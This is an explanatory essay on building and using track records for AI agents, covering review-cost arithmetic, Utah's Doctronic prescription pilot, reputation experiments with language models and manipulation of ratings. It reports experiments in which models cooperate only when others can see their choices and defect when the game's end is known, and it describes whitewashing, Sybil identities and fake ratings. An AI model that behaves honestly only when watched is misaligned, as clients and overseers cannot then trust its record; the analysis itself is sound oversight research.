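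Raskar and colleagues propose credentials that last less than five minutes, so an issuer can withdraw one within that time by not renewing it. This helps when the issuer learns of a problem, but renewing a credential doesn't update the evidence behind it. An issuer could sign the same January benchmark score every few minutes until December. A credential therefore needs the date of the test as well as the date of the signature, and their AgentFacts example gives both.

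AgentDID adds a live check in which the relying party asks the agent to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash within a time limit. Passing shows that the agent is running and can use its tools. A model that was much worse at bookkeeping could still pass, so a client would learn more by testing the agent on practice accounts with known answers.

If the operator had switched to a model that fails on 30 percent of accounts, it would fail on at least one of ten practice accounts 97 percent of the time. But a model that fails on only 5 percent would fail on at least one of the ten 40 percent of the time, so after a single failure the client should set more practice accounts before she rejects the credential.

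## Using a record to decide how much to delegate

Even with a signed and current record, the client has to decide whether to use the agent's work as is or pay someone to check it first. The decision depends on both how often the agent makes errors and how much an error would cost her.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an uncorrected error costs the client $2,000 in penalties and repair work, and a review costs $40. Without a review, her expected loss per account is d × L, the draft error rate times the $2,000. With a review, she pays the cost R and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses an error. Her expected cost is then R + d(1 − c)L, where c is the catch rate. The review is worth paying for if this is the smaller amount, which simplifies to:

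d × c × L > R

If the reviewer catches 90 percent of errors, a review saves more than it costs when the draft error rate is above 40/(0.9 × 2,000), or 2.2 percent, where 40 is the cost of a review and 2,000 is the cost of an error. By the rule of three, an agent would need to complete about 135 jobs in a row without errors or help to show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 2.2 percent.

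This standard is cautious. With a uniform prior, the expected error rate falls below 2.2 percent after 44 accounts without an error, and a client who wants the lowest average cost could drop the review at that point. But an agent that gets 5 percent of drafts wrong has about a one in ten chance of closing 44 accounts without an error, and about a one in a thousand chance of closing 135. If the client dropped the review for such an agent, each account would cost her $50 more on average.

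The bookkeeper reviewed all 200 accounts that he and his agent have closed, so none of them counts towards the 135. Their 5 percent failure rate could mean that he catches nothing and his review wastes $40 an account, or that he repairs 45 percent of the drafts and prevents losses of $900 an account. Even if all 200 had succeeded, that wouldn't justify dropping the review, because a bookkeeper who caught every error could get the same result with a terrible agent.

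The client could settle the question with the saved drafts. In the audit described earlier, he repaired 32 accounts and spoiled 2, so 30 more of the 200 accounts ended up correct. If each error costs $2,000, he saves an average of $300 per account and costs $40. The client should keep him unless an error would cost her less than about $267. A café owner who would lose only an afternoon to an error might reasonably do without him.

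The client can apply the rule without knowing d and c separately, because d × c is the share of drafts that the reviewer rightly corrects. The review is worth its fee when this share is above R/L, here 2 percent. If the share falls below 2 percent, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped checking carefully. The reviewer isn't worth his fee in either case, but in the second case a more careful reviewer would be.

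The loss in the rule is an average, so it has to include rare disasters. Suppose one draft in 10,000 would lead a large company to pay a forged invoice for $1 million. A reviewer who caught nine in ten of these drafts would be worth $90 a draft, even if the reviewer caught no other errors. The company would need about 30,000 clean jobs to show that the risk was below one in 10,000.

### Raising the limits as evidence grows

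Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which agents with thin records face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their work, and get more freedom as the evidence grows. A client can use the review rule to decide how high to set the caps. After n clean unaided jobs, the upper bound on the draft error rate is about 3/n, so the client can skip the review if an error would cost less than R × n/(3c). With the same review cost and catch rate as before, each clean job adds about $15 to the cap.

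| Clean unaided jobs | Upper bound on the draft error rate | Largest loss at which the client can skip the review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | about $300 |
| 60 | 5% | about $900 |
| 135 | 2.2% | $2,000 |
| 675 | 0.4% | $10,000 |

The agent can still draft larger jobs if someone reviews them. Setbacks should lower the cap. One error among 135 jobs would cut it from $2,000 to less than $1,300. If the operator changed the model and the platform counted each old job as a tenth of a new one, the cap for an agent with 200 clean jobs would drop from about $3,000 to about $300.

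The platform also needs a limit on the agent's total work. A cap of $300 per job gives little protection if copies of the agent close accounts for 1,000 cafés at once and all make the same mistake. (A later section deals with operators who build a record on small jobs to exploit it on a large one.)

Agents with long records still need occasional checks. Suppose the platform reviews one account in ten, and an unannounced update raises the draft error rate to 30 percent. Each account then has a 2.7 percent chance of being both reviewed and found wrong, so the platform would find its first error after about 37 accounts on average, 11 of them wrong. If the developer announces the update, the platform can review every account for a while and will typically find an error within the first four.

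The right amount of oversight also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when results are hard to verify, the client needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive supervision. For some high-stakes work, supervision could make using an agent more expensive than hiring a person. They also ask how many agents an expert can oversee before fatigue makes the oversight inaccurate. A platform that requires review for every new agent may overload its reviewers, who would then miss more of the mistakes the review was meant to catch.

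### Limiting losses without a record

A client can also reduce what she stands to lose, even if she knows nothing about the agent. The simplest way is to give it only work that she can undo. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. If the client can correct her accounts before she files her tax return, an error might cost $100 instead of $2,000. A $40 review of each account would then be worth paying for only if the agent got more than 44 percent of drafts wrong. But somebody has to find the error in time, so she should still have the books checked once before filing.

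Escrow protects the client's payment because the platform holds the money until she accepts the work, then releases it to the operator. If the fee is $150, she can recover at most $150 of a $2,000 loss, and only if she notices the error before she accepts. Nobody noticed the oven error in account 137 until more than three months after delivery.

A bond can cover the whole loss. The operator deposits its own money, and the platform compensates the client from it. At 10 percent annual interest, tying up $2,000 for six months costs the operator $100, more than twice the price of a review. One deposit could cover many jobs more cheaply, but a fault that affected all of them would exhaust it.

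Insurance spreads the cost of errors over many clients. If an agent gets 5 percent of drafts wrong and each error loses $2,000, an insurer would have to charge at least $100 an account. If a $40 review caught 90 percent of the errors, the premium could fall to $10, for a total of $50. A sensible insurer would therefore require the review. The insurer would still need some estimate of the error rate to set the premium, so insurance doesn't remove the need for a record.

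### Newcomers

A new agent can't earn a record until someone gives it work, so even a good agent will never get one if every client waits for others to try it first. Remedies mentioned in earlier sections include larger deposits, demonstration tasks and a share of low-stakes jobs reserved for newcomers.

An agent can also build its record on reviewed work if the platform saves the drafts and somebody marks them. Reviewing 135 drafts at $40 each costs $5,400. A client with monthly accounts would need more than 11 years to collect that many, and later clients would get most of the benefit. She has little reason to pay for the reviews, so the operator or the platform probably has to. If later clients pay the operator the $40 they save on each review, the operator recovers the $5,400 after another 135 jobs.

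A strict standard will also turn away good newcomers. An agent with a draft error rate of 1 percent is well below the 2.2 percent threshold, but it has only a 26 percent chance of closing 135 accounts without an error. The platform should collect more evidence by letting an agent continue after its first mistake.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In Utah, an AI chatbot run by the American health company Doctronic is building a record of this kind by renewing prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The law normally allows only licensed professionals to do this, but Utah can waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Despite its title, both sides signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and Doctronic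 may ask for one extension of up to 12 more.

A patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The system checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment is working. It either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. The approved list contains about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injectables. A renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

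The agreement sets out three phases, with less review in each.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Under the agreement, it is 250 patients in all, and Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same figure. A total of 250 provides much less evidence, because spread over 190 drugs it is little more than one patient per drug. Physicians could complete the first phase without seeing any renewals of some of the riskier medicines.

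Accounts of the second phase differ too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample, whereas the agreement requires a review of every decision for all 1,000 patients. If there is one decision per patient and the reviews find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3 percent after 1,000 reviews and 3 percent after 100.

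The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. In April 2026, the state said Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase. Without pass marks, officials have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

### The first results

Before the launch, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases, and their treatment plans matched in 99.2 percent. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so this is weak evidence that the AI can tell when an old prescription no longer suits a patient.

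According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

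In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures.

| AI's decision | Share of cases | Reviewing physician's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% agreed; 9% wanted more information, such as laboratory results |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | 69% agreed; 31% thought the AI was too cautious |

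Physicians therefore agreed with the AI in about 85 percent of all cases. The more serious disagreements, in which the AI would have renewed and the physician wanted to know more, were about 6.5 percent of the total.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare. When one of them wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97 percent of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one physician thought renewal was appropriate. In the other 3 percent, both wanted more information. The second physician therefore sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

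The second review could only raise agreement, because it didn't cover renewals that the first physician had approved. If second physicians had also reviewed those and questioned 5 percent of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86 percent of the AI's recommendations. But the disputes show that physicians often disagree about renewals, so a single physician's objection doesn't prove that the AI was wrong.

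The physicians' agreement also doesn't prove that the AI was right. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate from information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a new symptom, both could have judged the renewal appropriate without knowing about it. The physicians also work for Doctronic, which wants to move to automatic renewals. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to do so soon.

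The sample was small, and neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. Even if all of the first 250 patients avoid serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would still be about 1.2 percent by the rule of three. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would seriously harm 1,200 people. The true rate is probably far lower, but 250 patients are too few to show that. Every renewal in this phase needs a physician's approval, so the bound applies to the AI and the physicians together. The figures on disagreement are more useful for judging the AI alone, because they describe its recommendations before anyone corrected them.

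The review rule shows how much evidence might be necessary. Suppose a review costs $10, a serious error does $500,000 of harm, and a physician catches 90 percent of such errors. Review is then worth its cost unless the AI makes serious errors in fewer than one in 45,000 renewals. Doctronic would need about 135,000 unaided renewals without a serious error to show that its error rate is that low. These figures are only illustrative, but even if the harm were a hundred times smaller, Doctronic would need about 1,350.

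Any change to the system would also make the early results less relevant. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians thought many referrals were too cautious. The 91 percent agreement would then apply only to the old settings. The extra approvals would be cases that the AI would previously have referred to physicians as doubtful, so physicians should review a new set of them before release.

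### The arguments over going ahead

The state mainly argues that patients already go without medicine they need. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cited estimates that 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that failure to take medicine as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. New patients can wait weeks or months for a first appointment, while the AI can handle a request in minutes. If a $40 or $10 review delays treatment, the review rule should count the harm from that delay as well as the price of the review.

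But only some of those deaths could involve a delayed renewal. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes medicines patients can't afford. Three months into the pilot, the state still had no robust evidence that it was helping patients.

The memorandum also argues that a fair comparison is with ordinary practice, which is often less careful than critics assume. Clinicians who cover for a colleague may approve a queue of renewals with little individual review. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of an uncontrolled medicine without a prescriber's approval. But the office concedes that these cases aren't equivalent. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may know her, and a full medical history matters most in long-term illness.

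The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also objected that they learned of the pilot only after it had launched. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, a clinician can work out whether the medicine is causing it.

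The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That review is a good reason to let the first phase continue and collect evidence, but it doesn't justify starting the later phases, when prescriptions will go out before a physician has seen them.

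Some of the criticism led to changes or proposals. The May memorandum recommended removing the heart drug flecainide and requiring extra checks for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. It called for laboratory tests for some of these, although it also said that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state later dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

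Liability was another weakness. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic had malpractice insurance that held the AI to the same standard as a physician. But the company's terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Insurance doesn't help an injured patient if the company can avoid paying the claim. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

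Stanford Law School's summary of a critique from March said no independent evaluation was planned. By about August the state had started one and formed a joint working group with the licensing board. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended. The article still relied on the figures from May.

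In a newer Utah pilot, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed eight topical acne treatments since 5 October. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are released and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10 percent each month. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees these reviews, so the company doesn't control the verdicts on its own product. The first phase is less than half as long as Doctronic's, but the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Under the review rule, it makes sense to require less evidence when an error would do less harm.

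## Whether a reputation at stake changes behaviour

A client can use the record of the 200 accounts as evidence of what the pair is like, and so predict how they will handle account 201. The record is also an asset that the pair could lose. A bookkeeper with 190 good accounts on record gets work that a newcomer doesn't, so he may check account 201 more carefully than he would if nobody kept a record.

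If an agent makes the same errors whether or not anyone records them, its record helps predict how it will do its next job but doesn't improve its work. An operator that behaves well only to protect its record may stop once it has nothing left to protect, and its record then becomes a poor predictor of its behaviour. A reputation can affect only what someone chooses. The agent didn't choose to record an oven as a repair, but the operator chose the model and decided whether to pay for a review.

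### How large a temptation a record can outweigh

Suppose an operator makes a profit of g on each honest job and could make an extra profit of G by cheating once, for instance by charging for a review that nobody did. Clients find out at once and never hire it again. Let δ be what a dollar of profit from the next job is worth to the operator today. It is less than 1 because the operator would rather have the money now and might go out of business first. The profits from all later jobs are then worth δg + δ²g + δ³g + …, which adds up to δg/(1 − δ). Cheating gives up this amount in return for G, so honesty pays when

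G ≤ δg/(1 − δ)

If an operator makes a profit of $10 a job and δ is 0.99, the limit is $990. The operator would lose by charging $40 for a review it skipped, but would gain by stealing a $5,000 payment. The limit is much lower under less favourable assumptions.

| Situation | Largest extra profit at which honesty still pays |
|---|---|
| As above | $990 |
| Competition cuts the profit to 10 cents a job | $9.90 |
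| Clients discover only one fraud in ten | $99 |
| The operator returns under a new name and loses only the next 20 jobs | $180 |
| Clients discover the first fraud 62 jobs later, and the operator cheats on all the jobs in between | $11 a job |

The delay in the last row is how long the error in account 137 went unnoticed, at four accounts a week. An operator that expects to be caught in three and a half months has little reason to stop after cheating once, so even a small extra profit on each job can tempt it. A platform's caps on new agents also help, because they limit what an operator can gain from any one job.

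The formula also assumes that there is always another job. If everyone knows which job is the last, the operator has no later profits to protect on that job, and clients expect it to cheat however it behaved before. Honesty on the second-to-last job therefore gains it nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first.

### Who has something to lose

The formula applies to whoever collects the profit, which is mainly the operator. The operator can protect its record by choosing a better model, testing updates or keeping the bookkeeper. If it plans to leave the business, it has less reason to do any of this, unless it can sell its name. The economist Steven Tadelis showed that a market for firms' names can keep even a retiring owner careful, because a good name sells for a higher price.

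The model's developer has little at stake in one agent's record. If the person and agent lose their clients, the developer loses the fees for those accounts, which may be a few dollars a month. The developer would care more about a fault that showed up in thousands of records, but only if those records named the model version.

The bookkeeper may have more to lose than either company. He works under his legal name, can't easily start again under another, and could lose his licence.

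The model earns no profit, and it responds to a threat to a reputation only if its training or instructions make it account for later consequences. The operator may also have replaced the model before those consequences arrive. A record can still affect which model does the work, because an operator that fears bad results can switch to a better model.

### Two parties behind one name

When a bookkeeper and the operator of an AI agent share a track record, each can rely on the other to protect it. Suppose the agent gets 20 percent of drafts wrong and the bookkeeper catches 80 percent of those errors, so 4 percent of drafts reach clients with errors. If the operator halves the agent's error rate to 10 percent, the pair's failure rate falls to 2 percent. Clients see only 2 points of the agent's 10-point improvement because the bookkeeper was already catching most of the errors, so the operator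 has less reason to pay for it.

The agent's improvement likewise makes the bookkeeper's care less valuable. Raising his catch rate from 80 to 90 percent would reduce the pair's failure rate by 2 percentage points with the old agent but only 1 with the improved one.

Sharing the profit makes the problem worse. Suppose an extra check costs the bookkeeper $20 of his time and protects $30 of the pair's future profit, which he and the operator split equally. His share of that profit is only $15, so he skips the check, although it is worth more than it costs. Giving him a larger share would fix this, but it would leave the operator with less reason to improve the agent. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that if only the joint result is visible and the members of a team divide exactly what they earn, no division gives all of them enough reason to do their best.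 One remedy is an outsider who takes money from everyone when the result is bad. A platform could do this by holding a deposit from each party and keeping both when an account fails.

A joint record can work in a similar way, because the harm to one party's reputation doesn't reduce the harm to the other's. If future clients hold both responsible for a failure, the bookkeeper could lose $30 of business and the operator another $30. The $20 check is then worth his time. But a joint record punishes a careful bookkeeper for a bad agent, and it fails if he can persuade clients that the agent was to blame. Saving and auditing the drafts is fairer, since each party then has a record of its own part.

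### Experiments with visible histories

Several research groups have tested whether AI models treat each other better when others can learn what they did. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a donor game. Players meet in random pairs, and one of them, the donor, decides how many of its points to give up. The other receives twice that number. Everyone ends up with more points if everyone gives, but each donor does better in the short run by keeping its points. No two players meet twice, so the player who receives the points can't repay the donor. The donor can benefit from giving only if later donors see what it gave and reward it.

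Vallinder and Hughes had 12 copies of one model play 12 rounds. The richer half survived, and new players wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. This continued for 10 generations, and the experiment was run five times for each of three models. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably became more cooperative on average, though two of its five runs failed. In those two, the first generation gave away an average of 44 and 47 percent of its points, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the successful runs. GPT-4o became less generous over the generations. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that the same rules produced cooperation in some groups and not in others.

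Donors could see what the recipient had last given, what the player who received it had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. When they saw only one step, cooperation increased less with Claude and did not increase at all with Gemini 1.5 Flash. This may be because a player that refuses to help a miser looks like a miser too, unless others can see whom it refused. A bookkeeping platform that counts declined jobs against a pair has a similar problem, so a pair that turns away a client with forged receipts should be able to record why.

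Even the shorter history showed the last donation, so this comparison can't measure the effect of having a reputation at all. A later experiment did include groups without a reputation system. *AI Reputation Systems*, by RNWY, a company that builds identity systems for agents, reports that cooperation among 20 agents running GPT-4o mini fell below 20 percent without a reputation system and reached 85 percent with one. The figures come from an early version of *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems) (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). They are correct for one of its games, in which agents decided over 200 rounds whether to join an energy-saving programme that was good for the community but inconvenient for them.

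In Ren and colleagues' system, RepuNet, an agent writes an assessment of its partner and of itself after each encounter, with a score from −1 to 1. It can also gossip about the partner and decide whether to deal with it again. Agents in the control groups had memories and a network of contacts but didn't assess each other or gossip.

| Game | Model | Cooperation with RepuNet | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
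| Prisoner's Dilemma | GPT-4o mini | 93% | 9% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Qwen3 plus | 95% | 10% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 25% |
| Energy-saving programme | GPT-4o mini | 85% | 19% |
| Investment | GPT-4o mini | 98% | 17% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if neither does. Half of the agents were instructed in their prompts to be self-interested, and half to be altruistic. If every agent made the same number of choices, the altruists with GPT-4o mini would have cooperated at most 18 percent of the time without RepuNet, and the self-interested agents at least 86 percent of the time with it. These effects are large, but fear of a bad reputation may not account for all of them. RepuNet also lets agents avoid bad partners, and it repeatedly prompts them to consider how others see them. An agent might behave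 better after such a prompt even if nobody else could read its assessment.

Participation in the energy-saving programme fell only from 85 to 81 percent when Ren and colleagues removed gossip, but to 29 percent when they removed the assessments instead. RNWY takes the research as a reason to show clients an agent's network of connections instead of a score. But the agents still had their network in the 29 percent case, so the experiment supports recording assessments more than it supports displaying connections.

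### Whether models respond to the future

If a model behaves well because of its record, as the formula describes, it should behave worse when later profits matter less. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In their version of the donor game, helping costs the donor 1 point and gives the recipient 5. A player who donates in one round receives in the next, so if everyone helps, a donor gets −1, then 5, then −1, and so on. With a discount factor of δ, the present value of these payoffs is (5δ − 1)/(1 − δ²). A donor that refuses gets nothing now or later if the others find out and stop helping it. Self-interested players can therefore sustain cooperation when the present value of helping is positive, which is when δ is above 0.2.

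They find out through gossip. The recipient posts a comment on the donor, which all later players can read. The comment takes one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Zhu and colleagues ran groups of nine agents for 36 rounds with five random seeds, and compared them with groups that couldn't gossip. They told the models that the game would continue indefinitely and gave them the value of δ. They also tested a market with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers save money by supplying low-quality goods but buyers can post reviews.

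| Model | Helped, no gossip, δ = 0.99 | Helped, gossip, δ = 0.99 | Helped, gossip, δ = 0.1 | High quality, no reviews | High quality, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 11% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 4% | 20% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 52% | 26% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 27% | 17% | 71% |
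| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 0% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 0% | 13% |

The first three models in the table behaved much as the formula predicts. They never helped when nobody would hear about it, usually helped when others would, and almost never helped when the future counted for little. They also refused almost every time when they knew the game would end after 36 rounds, even with gossip. So a model can respond to a reputation at stake, at least when its instructions describe the stakes.

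That isn't wholly reassuring for a client, because a model that is honest only when it benefits from honesty may cheat if its operator tells it that the business closes next week. She would be better off with a model that works honestly whether or not anyone is watching, and its record would then matter to her only as evidence of how it behaves. In the market, o4-mini looks somewhat like such a model, because it supplied high quality about as often without reviews as with them. But in the donor game it never helped unless others would hear about it, so its behaviour in one game was a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

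The form of the record mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the prompt explained which number was good. Even with the explanation, several models cooperated less than they had with written comments. A high δ makes cooperation possible but not certain. If no donor acts on what it reads, each donor's best choice is still to refuse help, which may be why some runs with Qwen3 and Gemini went badly.

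All of these experiments differ from paid work in ways that probably make reputation look more effective than it is. The donor in the gossip game reads that the comment about it will be "permanently logged and visible to all future agents", a reminder that few bookkeeping agents get. The players also can't return under a new name. The recipient can always see whether the donor helped, whereas a café owner may never learn that nobody reviewed her accounts. These classic games may also have been in the models' training data, as Vallinder and Hughes point out.

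A marketplace could run a better test on real jobs by having a second accountant mark a random sample of accounts in three groups. In the first group, the operators would know in advance that the result would go on their record. In the second, only the agent would be told this, in its instructions. In the third, the marking would be for research only and would not go on any record. With about 430 accounts in each group, the marketplace would have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 percent. If accuracy rose only when the operators knew, the record would be working by influencing which models and reviewers they chose, and the marketplace would gain little by reminding the agents that they have a reputation to lose.

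## How records are manipulated, and the defences

An operator can fake a good record in several ways. It can abandon a bad record by taking a new name, arrange its own ratings, pick jobs that make it look good, or take credit for someone else's work. These attacks corrupt different parts of the record and need different defences. Most of the defences also burden honest people, usually by making it harder for newcomers to start or by revealing more about everyone.

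### New names and fake names

Whitewashing works because a platform can't tell a cheat who returns under a new name from an honest newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models how this harms everyone else. Players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. Everyone can see what each name did in the past, but players can change their names for free.

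If names were permanent, players could trust newcomers and punish only those who had cheated. With free names, a player could cheat in every round, return under a new name and collect 2 points each time. To deter this, the others have to make a new name worth less than an old one by treating all newcomers worse. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them without penalty. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, the dues lower the average payoff by about 5 percent.

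Friedman and Resnick also proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. For instance, players could welcome newcomers until someone cheats, and then all stop cooperating for good. This would deter deliberate cheating, but a single mistake would end all cooperation.

On a bookkeeping platform, newcomers could pay their dues by charging lower fees. If an operator can gain $40 by charging for a review it skipped, a new name has to cost at least $40, for example through a $5 discount on each of the first eight jobs. If the operator could steal $5,000, the dues would have to be $5,000, which few honest newcomers could afford. The caps on new agents described earlier would lower the dues needed.

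According to Friedman and Resnick, capping the size of newcomers' jobs is less efficient than making newcomers transfer something to established players. A discount benefits the client, whereas a cap can leave large jobs undone, which benefits no one. But their model doesn't include skill. A cap also protects clients from a newcomer who is honest but bad at bookkeeping, so it still makes sense for AI agents.

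An entry fee has a similar effect to dues but can exclude people with little money. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players mind losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A player gains 1 point by cheating once, so a fee that deters rich players must be worth at least 100 points to poor ones. Poor players earn only about 10 points during an average stay, so they would never join. A $500 fee might keep out a bookkeeper with one agent but not deter a company that runs thousands. A returnable deposit costs honest operators less, but somebody has to decide who forfeits it.

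Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. A registrar can issue these pseudonyms without learning who uses which one.

1. An operator creates a new pair of cryptographic keys. It disguises the public key by multiplying it by a secret random number, then signs the request with its real identity.

2. The registrar checks that this operator has never had a pseudonym in this community, and signs the disguised key. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter.

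3. The operator removes the disguise. It now has a key with the registrar's valid signature, but the registrar has never seen the key and can't connect it to the operator.

This would avoid the database of agents and their owners that worried Chan and colleagues. Clients could distrust anyone without such a pseudonym and give new holders a fair chance, because a cheat couldn't get a second one. The registrar could still guess who owns a key if it first appeared on a day when only one operator registered, so operators should wait a while before using theirs. A dishonest operator could also get extra pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities or registering several subsidiaries. An honest operator with a bad first year could never start afresh.

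Ford and Strauss (2008) similarly argue that accountability usually fails because people can throw identities away, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each gets one online persona. An agent's operator can attend such a party, though the agent itself can't.

An operator can also use many identities at once, for example to rate its own agent. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that a large network can't realistically rule out these "Sybil" identities unless a central authority verifies who is who. Without one, the only direct way to establish that two parties are different is to set them a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit.

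The puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. Everyone must also solve the puzzles at the same time, because otherwise an attacker could use the same computer for one identity after another. Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If recommendations from five members are enough to join the network, an attacker who gets five identities in can add as many more as they like.

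Central checks have drawbacks too. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check identities by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive, and cancel any that are lost or stolen. A platform can keep this work manageable by checking operators instead of agents, since one operator may run thousands of agents.

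### Fake praise and false complaints

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, on a scale that ends at v, and its operator's friends add k top ratings. The new average is (nm + kv)/(n + k). It reaches a threshold τ when k(v − τ) is at least n(τ − m), so the number of fake ratings needed is

k = n(τ − m)/(v − τ), rounded up

| Honest ratings | Their average | Target | Ratings of 100 needed |
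|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 90 | 1 |
| 20 | 80 | 90 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 95 | 60 |
| 200 | 80 | 90 | 200 |

A long record therefore gives some protection, but new agents have short ones. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to study ERC-8004, where a single top rating was enough for the typical agent.

If a platform doesn't cap ratings, an attacker can raise an average to any level with a single rating. For example, if 20 ratings average 80, adding one rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290 raises the average to 90. A cap of 100 would block that rating.

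The median, or middle rating, also resists extreme values. As Xiong and colleagues note, an attacker needs to control about half the ratings to move it anywhere he likes. But he may need far fewer to move it past a given threshold. If ten clients gave 65 and ten gave 95, both the average and the median are 80. One extra rating of 100 raises the median to 95, while it takes 20 such ratings to raise the average to 90.

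The median also loses too much information when jobs either pass or fail. A pair with 190 successes in 200 jobs and a pair with 110 both have a median result of "success". A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest, keeps more information. Dropping the top and bottom tenth would remove the rating of 290. It wouldn't help against 20 ratings of 100 added to 20 honest ones of 80, because equal numbers of each would remain and the average would still be 90. A robust average therefore protects against a few extreme ratings, but not against an attacker with many identities.

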